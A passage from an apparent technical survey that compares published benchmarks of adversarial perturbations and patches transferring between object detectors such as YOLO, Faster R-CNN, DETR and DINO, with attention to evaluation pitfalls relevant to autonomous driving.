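Such a test is feasible, but the detector must stay unchanged during the attack. Li and Shafto's experiments with random pairs took about 100 days of computing on a single graphics processor, but they covered 60 combinations of detector, goal and number of steps, each with and without a pixel limit. One untargeted PGD attack on one detector needs only a small fraction of that time. MMDetection, the software they used, computes gradients only in training mode, when a network may also update its internal averages with every image it processes. Li and Shafto therefore reset the model after each attack step. Without the reset, the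 attack would gradually change the detector, and the finished perturbation would fit the altered detector instead of the original.

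## Results when an attack made on one detector is tried on another

Newer detectors appear most robust in transfer tests, where the attacker computes the perturbation without the target's weights. But this may be because the attack was made on a detector too different from them.

### Why a perturbation may carry over

Detectors that learn from the same photographs to find the same objects come to rely on many of the same edges, textures and shapes. A change that weakens the evidence for a car in one detector therefore tends to weaken it in another, and the resemblance does not have to be close. In the earlier example, moving every pixel value by 8 units in its worse direction raised the loss by about 9.8. Suppose a second detector has gradients of the same size, but only a share *q* of the values moved in the direction that raises its loss. The other values lower it, so the total is

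$$\text{rise in loss} \approx 9.8 \times (2q - 1)$$

Random noise has a *q* of 0.5, so its effects cancel. The loss rises by about 1.0 if *q* is 0.55 and by about 2.0 if it is 0.6. These figures are rough because the real loss is not linear, but they show how two detectors that agree on slightly more than half of the pixel values can share a weakness that noise would not expose.

A shared backbone should raise *q*. Many detectors start from the same pre-trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, although each then adjusts the weights during its own training. Different training images, input sizes and backbones lower *q*. Running the attack for more steps can also lower *q*, because each step fits the perturbation more closely to the source detector, including quirks that no other detector has.

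### Reading a source-by-target table

The basic tool for studying transfer is a table with a row for each target, a column for each source and the loss of accuracy in each cell. The diagonal, where source and target are the same model, gives the full-access results. A column shows how well attacks made on one source transfer to the targets, and a row shows how well one target resists attacks from the different sources.

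Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD to fill in a seven-by-seven table of this kind, with one source detector at a time, a budget of 10 and 500 COCO images. The table below shows the relative drops in mAP for five of their detectors. GLIP is a detector pre-trained on images paired with text. The noise column comes from their separate test of detectors, including several versions of GLIP, on all 5,000 validation images.

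| Target | Random noise | Faster R-CNN as source | RetinaNet as source | YOLOv3 as source | DETR as source | GLIP as source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.9% | 17.4% | 14.0% | 10.2% | 9.0% | 8.8% |
| RetinaNet | 5.8% | 19.1% | 27.4% | 10.3% | 11.3% | 8.4% |
| YOLOv3 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 22.8% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| DETR | 5.5% | 7.4% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| GLIP | 3.3% to 4.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 3.0% | 14.9% |

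Transfer is strongest between Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, which both have a ResNet-50 backbone. DETR and FCOS also have this backbone, but no transferred perturbation lowered the mAP of either by more than 9%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a shared backbone generally helps the attacker but does not guarantee a large effect. For many of the other detector pairs, the transferred attack lowered mAP by only a few points more than noise did, so there is little transfer to explain.

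In the DETR row, the attack computed on DETR itself did no more damage than the ones computed on other models. A likelier explanation is that EBAD does not work well on DETR, though Nguyen and colleagues take DETR's small full-access drop as a sign of robustness. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) reports that ten steps of PGD with a limit of 10 reduced a DETR model's AP on COCO from 42.0 to 9.5.

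A small version of YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone, designed for phones, had the largest drop of the seven detectors under full-access attacks (43.4%) and the smallest average drop under transferred attacks (4.4%). Its robustness ranking therefore depends on which type of attack is tested.

### Seven detectors under four attacks

Winter and colleagues ran the most informative transfer benchmark of the group, because it includes a much stronger attack. They tested seven detectors trained on COCO, using images from VOC 2007. OSFD, the untargeted attack on features, used YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN (a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object) separately as source detectors. EBAD and CAA each used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together, and PhantomSponges used only YOLOv3.

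The table shows the relative drop in mAP at an IoU of 0.5. Asterisks mark targets that were also sources for that attack. EBAD and CAA ran at their ε = 30 settings, and the EBAD column is for the version tuned on YOLOv3.

| Target and backbone | Clean mAP | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | EBAD | CAA | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 75.8 | 91.3%* | 70.4% | 67.3% | 74.5%* | 92.1%* | 16.0%* |
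| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% | 39.0% | 41.2% | 18.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 90.7% | 95.7%* | 89.8% | 72.5%* | 95.7%* | 17.2% |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% | 53.9% | 54.7% | 18.4% |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4%* | 17.1% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| YOLOX, CSPNet | 87.5 | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 19.1% |
| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 2.3% |

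OSFD perturbations made on YOLOv3 left YOLOX with an mAP of about 14 and DINO with about 65. Those made on Mask R-CNN reduced the mAP of Mask R-CNN itself to about 0.5 and that of DINO to about 54.

Detectors are usually most vulnerable to perturbations made on a detector with a similar backbone or design. Perturbations from Faster R-CNN did the most damage to FCOS and DETR, which have the same type of backbone. Those from YOLOv3 did the most damage to YOLOX, whose design grew out of YOLOv3. For DINO, the most damaging source was the Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone. Winter and colleagues write that YOLOv3 was the better source for every target except DINO, but their OSFD figures for FCOS and DETR contradict this.

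YOLOX lost 12.1% to EBAD but 84.3% to OSFD, which shows how much the result depends on the attack. An evaluator who had run only EBAD and CAA would have called YOLOX robust and missed its vulnerability to OSFD with the much older YOLOv3 as the source. OSFD's perturbations were smaller than EBAD's by both L2 and LPIPS, so perturbation size does not explain the difference.

PhantomSponges did slightly less damage to YOLOv3, the detector it was made on, than to most of the others. If the perturbation had exploited weaknesses specific to YOLOv3, it should have damaged YOLOv3 most. The similar damage across detectors suggests that the perturbation degrades the images in general, but the benchmark has no random-noise control that could confirm this.

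A second table in the paper splits these results into AP_loc, which measures localization, and CSR, which measures classification. Its rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical in every column, including the clean results. One row is almost certainly a copying error, so the mAP figures are a safer basis for comparing those two detectors.

### What DINO's result can support

Winter and colleagues observe that the most recent models, YOLOX and DINO, are more robust, and that attacks on convolutional networks transfer poorly to transformers. DINO stands out in every column of their results, but it is hard to draw either conclusion from one detector.

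Besides DINO, two detectors in the benchmark contain transformers. DETR has a transformer behind a convolutional backbone, and the Mask R-CNN has a transformer backbone with a convolutional head. OSFD perturbations made on YOLOv3, which is fully convolutional, reduced DETR's mAP by 89.5% and the Mask R-CNN's by 85.5%. A transformer in only one of these places is evidently not enough to stop a transferred attack. DINO has transformers in both places, but it also has the largest backbone in the test, Swin-L, which is a far larger version of the Mask R-CNN's Swin-T.

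The trend over time is also uneven. Under OSFD attacks made on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN (2015) lost 90.7%, DETR (2020) 89.5%, YOLOX (2021) 84.3% and DINO (2022) 27.3%. YOLOX's loss was only 6.4 percentage points lower than Faster R-CNN's despite six years of new designs, while DINO's was 57 points lower than YOLOX's.

Winter and colleagues suggest that YOLOX and DINO did well partly because neither was used as a source, unlike YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which faced attacks computed on their own weights. But FCOS and DETR were never sources either, and they lost about 90% or more to OSFD. A better argument is that no source closely resembled DINO. Switching from a Faster R-CNN source to one with a Swin backbone raised DINO's loss from 15.4% to 40.2%, and a source with Swin-L, or another DINO model, might raise it further. Winter and colleagues note that most published attack code relies on older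 software that does not include detectors such as DINO, so the newest detectors are mostly tested on perturbations made on old ones.

DINO's lead still matters to someone choosing among these seven model files today, since an attacker with the same tools would have the same difficulty. It is weaker evidence of DINO's robustness to new attacks or in driving. For driving, this is because COCO and VOC show everyday scenes, and a detector retrained on road images would have different weights.

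### Detectors trained on images and text

Nguyen and colleagues tested a wider range of recent models. They made three sets of EBAD images from COCO, each with a different group of source models, and used RetinaNet to tune the perturbations. The group of two contained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and the group of four added FCOS and SSD. They ran the images on 23 trained models, including some of the source models. The table gives the relative drop in mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for six models that were in none of the groups.

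| Target and backbone | Random noise | Two sources | Four sources | YOLOv3 and GLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 5.3% | 14.5% | 22.7% | 12.1% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 2.4% | 7.0% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 16.6% | 25.5% | 12.5% |
| RTMDet, large | 3.8% | 7.4% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2.9% | 5.8% | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 4.8% |

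Using four source detectors instead of two increased the damage to every target. Replacing Faster R-CNN with GLIP in the pair of sources reduced the damage to the older detectors and increased it for Grounding DINO and the large GLIP model. This again suggests that attacks work best on detectors related to the source, although attacks made on the four convolutional detectors damaged Grounding DINO and the large GLIP model more than attacks made on the pair with GLIP.

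Nguyen and colleagues find that newer detectors clearly tend to have smaller drops. They suggest new architectures, new training methods and larger training sets as possible reasons, but do not test them separately. The small YOLOv3, a 2018 design with a backbone made for phones, does not fit the trend. Its drops are about the same as those of the large RTMDet model from 2022.

Sensitivity to random noise, shown in the noise column, explains part of the trend. With four sources, Faster R-CNN lost 3.6 times as much of its mAP as GLIP did, but it also lost 2.7 times as much under random noise. The transferred attack did 4.3 times as much damage as noise to Faster R-CNN and 3.3 times as much to GLIP, a much narrower gap between the two detectors. GLIP seems to tolerate small pixel changes of any kind better, which is useful in a car but is not a specific resistance to transferred attacks.

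Within a single design, a larger backbone seems to reduce the loss. When the attack was made on two source detectors, GLIP lost 7.1% with a Swin-T backbone and 4.3% with Swin-L. Its loss under noise fell in almost the same proportion, from 3.3% to 1.9%. The two GLIP models may also differ in their training data, so this only weakly suggests that the size of DINO's backbone contributed to its result in the other benchmark.

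Accuracy fell most on small objects. In the test with four sources, GLIP with Swin-L lost 16.1% of its accuracy on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, 8.9% on medium ones and 4.3% on those larger than 96 by 96. For Faster R-CNN with ResNeXt-101, the losses were 31.3%, 24.8% and 21.5%. A distant traffic light can fall into the smallest group, so an average over all objects may understate the risk on the road. Noise may also affect small objects more, but Nguyen and colleagues do not break down the noise results by size.

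### Transfer from DETR to its relatives and to Faster R-CNN

Both of those benchmarks mostly tested perturbations made on older detectors against newer ones. Nazeri and colleagues did the reverse, making perturbations on four DETR models and testing them on the same four models and the older Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. The DETR models had ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 backbones, each in a standard version and one with a finer feature grid. The team used COCO and the driving dataset KITTI, and retrained all five detectors for KITTI.

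They summarize each result as a transfer rate, which divides the AP points that the target lost by the points that the source lost to the same images:

$$TR = \frac{AP_{clean}^{target} - AP_{attacked}^{target}}{AP_{clean}^{source} - AP_{attacked}^{source}}$$

PGD attacks transferred almost completely between DETR versions, with rates of 94% to 109% on COCO and 90% to 110% on KITTI. An attacker who knows that a car uses one of these versions, but not which one, would lose hardly any effectiveness by guessing wrong.

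Nazeri and colleagues describe transfer to Faster R-CNN as limited, with rates of 51% to 71% on COCO. They report that FGSM transferred best and may therefore be useful to an attacker without access to the target. The rates are misleading because FGSM did so little damage to the detector it was made on. This table shows how many points Faster R-CNN lost, calculated from the other figures, for perturbations made on the standard DETR with ResNet-50. C&W (Carlini and Wagner) penalises the total size of the change instead of limiting the change to each pixel. The last row is the researchers' own extension of C&W, which also raises the losses of DETR's intermediate layers.

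| Attack | Points lost by DETR | Transfer rate | Points lost by Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.7 | 66.9% | 8.5 |
| PGD | 32.5 | 54.8% | 17.8 |
| C&W | 31.5 | 66.7% | 21.0 |
| Extended C&W | 33.6 | 43.5% | 14.6 |

FGSM has the highest transfer rate but does the least damage, less than half as much as PGD. The extended C&W attack scores two points higher than ordinary C&W on DETR and six points lower on Faster R-CNN, as expected, since its perturbation is fitted to layers that only DETR has.

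On KITTI, the rates for Faster R-CNN were 72% to 106%, too high to call the transfer limited. PGD images made on the same DETR model lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 55.3 to about 29, a loss of nearly half. Nazeri and colleagues link the higher rates to Faster R-CNN's high clean score on KITTI and suggest a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The formula could explain them more simply, because a target with a high clean score has more points to lose. Its rate can therefore exceed 100% even when it loses a smaller share of its accuracy than the source. When the rate was 106%, Faster R-CNN lost about a third of its AP, while the DETR source lost half.

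They also propose running several different detectors together as a defence, since perturbations made on DETR do less harm to Faster R-CNN. The KITTI results make this less attractive, because the second detector would have lost much of its accuracy along with the first.

### Larger models as sources

In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) used each of the five YOLOv8 sizes, from n (the smallest) to x, as both source and target, along with Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and a detector with a Swin-T backbone. Their attack raises the whole training loss but changes only the pixels inside the boxes that the source detects. It can stop when no boxes remain or when the image reaches a set level of distortion.

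The table shows part of their COCO results, as mAP after the attack. The mAP is calculated using only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.50, so it is lower than the usual COCO scores.

| Target | No attack | YOLOv8n as source | YOLOv8m as source | YOLOv8x as source | Faster R-CNN as source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 25.0 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| YOLOv8x | 40.0 | 29.5 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
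| Faster R-CNN | 27.9 | 13.6 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| RetinaNet | 22.9 | 10.7 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Swin-T detector | 32.5 | 17.2 | 10.7 | 8.6 | 12.7 |

Perturbations made on larger YOLOv8 models did more damage to other detectors. Those made on YOLOv8n removed 26% of YOLOv8x's mAP, while those made on YOLOv8x removed 94% of YOLOv8n's. The pattern also holds for the three target detectors outside the YOLO family. Pham and colleagues suggest that perturbations made on more complex models act on features that many detectors share.

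However, the larger models also required larger perturbations. Pham and colleagues measure distortion as 1 minus the correlation between the original and the altered image. For one photograph of a bear, the distortion was 0.0004 with YOLOv8n as the source and 0.0564 with YOLOv8x, about 140 times as much. A stronger perturbation would probably do more damage to every target, whichever model it came from. Comparing the sources at equal distortion would separate the effect of the source model from that of perturbation strength.

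Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN worked better against YOLOv8x than those made on YOLOv8n or YOLOv8m, so attacking from a model in the same family did not guarantee success. The Faster R-CNN perturbations were most effective on RetinaNet, where they cut mAP from 22.9 to 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues also found strong transfer between these two detectors, using a different attack.

The results on VOC 2012 are harder to believe than those on COCO. Perturbations made on YOLOv8n removed 26% of YOLOv8x's mAP on COCO but 98% on VOC. When the perturbations came from Faster R-CNN, the same target had similar losses on the two datasets, 65% and 69%. On VOC, perturbations made on YOLOv8x damaged YOLOv8n slightly more than those made on YOLOv8n itself. This could happen if the YOLOv8 perturbations had degraded the VOC images so badly that any detector would fail. Pham and colleagues report no random-noise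 control that could rule this out. Until someone repeats the test at a fixed distortion, the COCO results are the better guide.

### When a perturbation fails to transfer

A detector can withstand a transferred attack for reasons unrelated to its design. Winter and colleagues left two attacks out of their benchmark after finding that small changes in the set-up removed most of the attacks' effect.

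TOG's untargeted attack left its own YOLOv3 file with an mAP of 1.9 and MMDetection's with 59.5. The scores were 17.22 and 66.87, respectively, after its vanishing attack, and below 21 and about 70 after its two mislabelling attacks. If TOG barely transfers between two copies of one architecture, its failure against YOLOv8 or DINO would be very weak evidence that those detectors are robust.

AFOG failed in a different way, since source and target were the same DETR model. Its perturbation budget was large, at 30, yet scaling the attacked images back to their original size raised the model's mAP from 13.2 to 66.6, compared with 80.3 on clean images. Two detectors that scale their input differently could therefore get very different results from the same AFOG images. An evaluator can check for this by applying the target's scaling steps to the attacked images and testing them on the source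 again. If the source's mAP also recovers, the scaling removed the perturbation, and the target's score is not evidence of robustness.

TOG was also weak on a custom set of road-sign images. Six detectors scored between 0.969 and 0.998 (out of 1) without an attack, and the table gives their scores after the attack.

| Attack and source | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv7 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RTMDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
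| None | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| TOG on YOLOv3 | 0.054 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.967 |
| TOG on Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.265 | 0.996 | 0.966 |

TOG nearly disabled YOLOv3, but the same images lowered the score of its direct successor, YOLOv4, by only 0.002. Scores on clean images were near perfect, so the task was probably easy, and a detector could lose some confidence and still find every sign. On harder images, the same perturbations might have lowered YOLOv4's score noticeably.

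However, DPAttack, which can change a limited set of pixels by any amount, did transfer to other detectors on the sign images. It lowered YOLOv3, the source detector, to 0.082, and the same altered images lowered YOLOv4 to 0.836, YOLOv7 to 0.893 and RTMDet to 0.769. Of the other detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD fell furthest, to 0.685 and 0.672, although they are less closely related to YOLOv3 than YOLOv4 and YOLOv7 are.

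## Testing patches across detector generations

The patch attack DPAttack transferred to road-sign detectors that TOG, a small-perturbation attack, had barely affected. How well a detector withstands small perturbations may therefore be a poor guide to how well it withstands patches.

A patch is visible and limited by its area instead of ε, and it has to keep working as the camera approaches and the angle and lighting change. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, consider it infeasible to make small changes to every pixel in the physical world. They distinguish patches, flat pictures fixed to an object, from camouflage, a texture that wraps around the whole object. Camouflage gives the attacker far more area, so results for the two should be reported separately.

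Even a plain gray patch hides part of the object and makes it harder to detect, so the evaluator has to compare the crafted patch with a control, a plain patch of the same size in the same place. The color of the plain patch also affects the result. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), SSD had an mAP of 56.9 with gray patches and 52.1 with white ones.

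### Averaging over viewing conditions

A pattern that fools a detector from one camera position may fail from the next, because a slight change of angle or light alters the pixels that the detector receives. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, addresses this while the attacker computes the patch. The attacker minimizes the detector's average score over many images and many simulated viewing conditions:

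$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\big[\, S\big(A(x,\, p,\, t)\big) \big]$$

Here *p* is the patch, *x* an image and *t* a random combination of conditions, such as an angle and a brightness. *A* draws the patch into the image under those conditions, and *S* is the detector's confidence in the object the attacker wants to hide.

Suppose one pattern lowers a detector's confidence in a pedestrian to 0.05 from straight ahead but leaves it at 0.80 from four other positions, for an average of 0.65. Another pattern lowers it to 0.30 from all five positions. EOT favors the second pattern because its average is lower, although it is weaker from straight ahead. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the second pattern hides the pedestrian from all five positions, while the first hides the pedestrian from only one.

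A patch can be expected to work only under conditions like those averaged over when it was computed. Widening that range of conditions also tends to make the patch weaker under any single one, so a comparison of two detectors should use patches computed over the same range.

Distance and light still affect the results after averaging. For *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed 30 printed patches in 540 frames. Average precision for detecting people rose from 60% close to the camera to 85% at nine metres, and the patches did less harm in brighter light. With 18 frames per patch, the test shows broad trends but is too small to distinguish between detectors of similar robustness.

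### Patterns made on other detectors

Two real photographs of a car never have quite the same shadows and viewing angle. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *PADetBench* by using the driving simulator CARLA. Their benchmark covers 23 published attacks and 48 detectors. For the main tests, they rendered each object in ten kinds of weather, from 16 directions and five distances, at three places, giving 2,400 images per object and pattern. They tested every detector on the same images.

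The patterns came from earlier work, so this is a transfer test for most of the detectors. The table shows mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for vehicles with normal paint, a random texture, or ACTIVE, a 2023 camouflage that was among the most effective attacks.

| Detector | Normal paint | Random texture | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (2015) | 77.2 | 37.5 | 14.1 |
| DETR (2020) | 63.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
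| Deformable DETR (2020) | 82.7 | 64.2 | 37.1 |
| YOLOv5 (2020) | 88.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| YOLOX (2021) | 90.8 | 76.6 | 68.3 |
| DINO (2022) | 78.0 | 35.1 | 23.6 |
| YOLOv7 (2022) | 90.6 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| RTMDet, small (2022) | 87.5 | 71.7 | 62.5 |
| YOLOv8 (2023) | 92.9 | 79.1 | 76.1 |

Random texture caused most of the damage to several detectors. It removed 39.7 points from Faster R-CNN's mAP, and the ACTIVE attack removed another 23.4. For YOLOv8, the figures were 13.8 and 3.0. Part of the YOLO models' advantage is therefore a tolerance of unusual paint, which has little to do with attacks. Lian and colleagues measure each attack's success rate against normal paint, so their rates include the effect of the random texture.

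Lian and colleagues found that most attacks worked poorly against the YOLO series and RTMDet, and they suggest that attack methods have not kept up with new detectors. However, their results do not show robustness rising steadily within the YOLO series. YOLOv8 lost 16.8 points to ACTIVE, while YOLOv5 lost 14.2. DINO, which was newer than YOLOv5 and YOLOX, lost far more than either.

The models also differed in size and training. The file names show a large YOLOv8 model trained for 500 passes over COCO and a DINO model with a ResNet-50 backbone trained for 12. Training length alone cannot explain the results, since DETR was trained for 150 passes and lost the largest share of its mAP.

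Lian and colleagues prefer recall to mAP because attacks aim to raise the error rate, which they define as 1 minus recall, or the share of real objects that the detector gets wrong. Under ACTIVE, YOLOv5's recall fell only from 97.5% to 96.7%, while its mAP fell by 14 points. The detector probably still drew a box around nearly every car but scored many of these boxes lower than false detections. A driving system that discards low-scoring boxes could therefore miss cars that are counted as found in this recall figure.

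Attacks on people were much weaker, mostly with success rates below 20%. Some were negative, meaning that a detector found more people with the pattern than without it. Lian and colleagues point out that many of these attacks use flat patches, while the strongest vehicle attacks account for an object's three-dimensional shape. Several attacks were also more effective against YOLOv7 in tests without rain, snow, fog, darkness or distant views.

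### Using two detectors to make one patch

AdvAD, the attack by Zhu and colleagues, computes a single patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together so that the patch will also work on other detectors. For AdvPatch, an older attack, Zhu and colleagues computed the patch on YOLOv5 alone. The table shows mAP on COCO.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gray | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
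| AdvPatch | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

Of the three detectors, only SSD was not a source for AdvAD, yet AdvAD lowered its mAP by 24.8 points compared with a gray patch, more than the 17.7 points Faster R-CNN lost. Surprisingly, patches made on Faster R-CNN and SSD reduced YOLOv5's mAP further (to 28.2) than patches made on YOLOv5 itself and SSD (to 33.1). With the second pair, the optimization may have concentrated on SSD, whose mAP fell to 21.0.

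Zhu and colleagues write that AdvAD consistently outperforms earlier attacks, but on VOC images AdvPatch did slightly more damage to YOLOv5 (18.6 against 19.2 mAP). They also tried AdvAD in CARLA and with printed patches, but they report those results only as example pictures, which show that the patch can work but not how often. Since YOLOv5 is the newest of the three detectors, the experiment provides no evidence about more recent generations.

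### Patches made on the detector under test

Zheng and colleagues tested defences against patches, and their results without a defence can also be used to compare detectors. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then applied these to test images from COCO and INRIA Person, a set of photographs of pedestrians, producing 94,000 images. They tested each detector on patches computed on its own weights. The table shows average precision for people at an IoU of 0.5, averaged over the attacks that hide them. NutNet, the best defence on average, removes regions that differ from ordinary image content before the detector runs.

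| Detector | No defence | With NutNet |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 21.7 | 68.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.4 | 85.4 |
| YOLOv4 | 40.0 | 82.8 |
| YOLOv5 | 46.0 | 80.9 |
| YOLOv7 | 65.1 | 63.7 |
| SSD | 16.6 | 69.2 |
| RetinaNet | 25.8 | 82.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.4 | 84.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 4.6 | 66.6 |

Without a defense, average precision rises with every YOLO version in the table. This is the clearest trend in favor of newer detectors in any of the patch tests, but the table has no results for clean images or plain patches, so some of the rise may reflect better ordinary detection. The averages for different detectors also probably cover different attacks, since there are only 94 patches for the 143 possible combinations of 13 attacks and 11 detectors.

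The trend does not extend beyond the YOLO family. Deformable DETR had by far the lowest score, and Faster R-CNN, from 2015, did as well as YOLOv5.

With the NutNet filter added, YOLOv7 ranked last and scored slightly lower than it did without the defence. The filter may have removed useful parts of the image along with the patch, so such filters need to be tested together with the detector. Zheng and colleagues also found that attacks designed with the defence in mind could substantially bypass existing defences.

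### Recent detectors and vision-language models

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested YOLO11, YOLO26 and RT-DETRv2, an improved version of RT-DETR. They also tested open-vocabulary detectors and vision-language models. Open-vocabulary detectors, such as Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, find objects that match a text description and aren't limited to a fixed list of classes, as closed-set detectors are. Vision-language models take an image and a written request and output bounding-box coordinates as text.

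The team computed one patch for each of 11 models, with full access, and added it digitally to 331 test images containing one person each. They measured a conditional attack success rate (cASR):

$$\text{cASR} = \frac{\text{people found with a gray patch but lost with the crafted one}}{\text{people found with a gray patch}}$$

A person counts as detected if at least one returned box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. Each model has its own denominator, so mistakes on clean images and the effect of covering the person do not count as successes.

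Liang and colleagues used the conventional confidence thresholds of 0.5 for closed-set detectors and 0.3 for open-vocabulary detectors, then repeated the test with other thresholds. The table shows how much the results changed.

| Detector | cASR at 0.1 | cASR at the usual threshold | cASR at the strictest threshold tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% | 78.3% (0.5) | 83.8% (0.7) |
| YOLO26s | 40.7% | 65.3% (0.5) | 67.9% (0.7) |
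| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% | 61.9% (0.5) | 68.6% (0.7) |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 18.2% (0.3) | 23.1% (0.4) |
| Grounding DINO, Tiny | 4.5% | 63.6% (0.3) | 81.2% (0.4) |
| Grounding DINO, Base | 3.6% | 54.9% (0.3) | 77.4% (0.4) |

At a threshold of 0.1, the two Grounding DINO models look the most robust. At 0.3, the Tiny version is close to YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2, and at 0.4 its cASR is higher than that of YOLO11s at 0.5. The comparison would be more informative if each model's threshold were set to give the same number of false boxes per clean image. Using 0.1 for every model would be unfair, because it may let through many false boxes and gives each model more chances to return one that happens to fit.

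YOLO26s did better than YOLO11s at every threshold tested, although the two have the same number of weights. The gap was wider on 999 street images from the self-driving car company Waymo, at 38.7% against 86.1%. This is good evidence that the newer model resists this attack better. Testing several patches per model would show whether the result also holds for other attacks. The ranking of YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2 is less certain, since it changed with the threshold and the images.

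The wording of the request can matter as much for a vision-language model as the threshold does for a detector. Liang and colleagues kept each patch the same and tried three other wordings.

| Model | Starts its answer with a special box marker | cASR with the original wording | cASR with three other wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | yes | 57.7% | 28.0% to 45.9% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | yes | 55.2% | 39.2% to 57.0% |
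| Qwen3-VL-2B | no | 20.1% | 17.1% to 17.9% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | no | 14.3% | 1.3% to 2.3% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | no | 9.2% | 19.7% to 42.7% |

With the original wording, MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the lowest cASR of the 11 models, but one of the other wordings raised it to 42.7%. Liang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models can be as vulnerable as detectors and that vulnerability varies more within each group than between the two groups.

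The attack makes a box less likely to appear. This works well on models that start a box with a special marker, because suppressing the marker removes the whole box. Models that write coordinates as ordinary text usually still return a box, so the attack succeeds only if the box moves far enough. Their low attack success rates are weak evidence of robustness, because a patch designed to move the box might do much more damage.

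A misplaced box may be harder to notice than a missing one. Of YOLO11s's 78.3% failure rate, 72.8 percentage points came from people who got no box. Qwen3-VL-2B always returned a box, and most of its failures were boxes that matched neither the person nor the patch.

### Training patch and detector in turn

All of these patches attacked detectors with ordinary training. A manufacturer could train a detector to resist a known patch, and an attacker could respond by computing a new one. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) repeated this exchange several times with YOLOv10 in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. A first-order patch attacks the ordinary detector, a second-order patch is computed on the detector's new weights after adversarial training on the first patch, and so on. The attack lowers the scores of both YOLOv10 heads, so it does not target only the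 head that the detector does not use.

Averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the ordinary detector's average precision for people was 0.59 on clean COCO images and 0.52 on images with plain gray patches. Adversarial training lowered average precision on clean images by at most 0.01. When each round of training used only one new patch, crafted patches still lowered average precision by an average of 0.10 more than gray ones, and by up to 0.16 more. These figures understate the effect on a person who carries a patch, because only about half of the people in the test images had one.

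Training on the three newest patches helped more, but the detectors partly lost their resistance to older ones. A detector trained on second-order patches did worse against first-order patches than the previous round's detector. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set prevented this loss. Even then, training restored only part of the accuracy that later patches had removed.

Bayer and colleagues also tested the patches on 21 ordinary detectors, from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. When training included all earlier patches, higher-order patches tended to do more damage, though the trend was uneven. When training used only the newest patches, the later patches transferred less well, but second-order patches still did clearly more damage than first-order ones. A benchmark that uses only first-order patches may therefore make ordinary detectors look more robust than they are.

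The reported transfer results are averages over all 21 detectors, so they do not show which YOLO version was most robust. Bayer and colleagues advise caution because they attacked only one class and different settings could produce stronger patches. Computing each patch took about three and a half hours, which limited the number of rounds.

### Whether small perturbations give the same order

The robustness ranking of detectors under patches and camouflage does not reliably match their ranking under small whole-image perturbations. The table compares relative drops in mAP for five designs. The OSFD figures come from the transfer benchmark by Winter and colleagues, with YOLOv3 as the source model, and the ACTIVE figures are derived from the results of Lian and colleagues.

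| Design | OSFD, whole image | ACTIVE, camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 27.3% | 69.7% |
| YOLOX | 84.3% | 24.8% |
| DETR | 89.5% | 92.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 90.7% | 81.7% |
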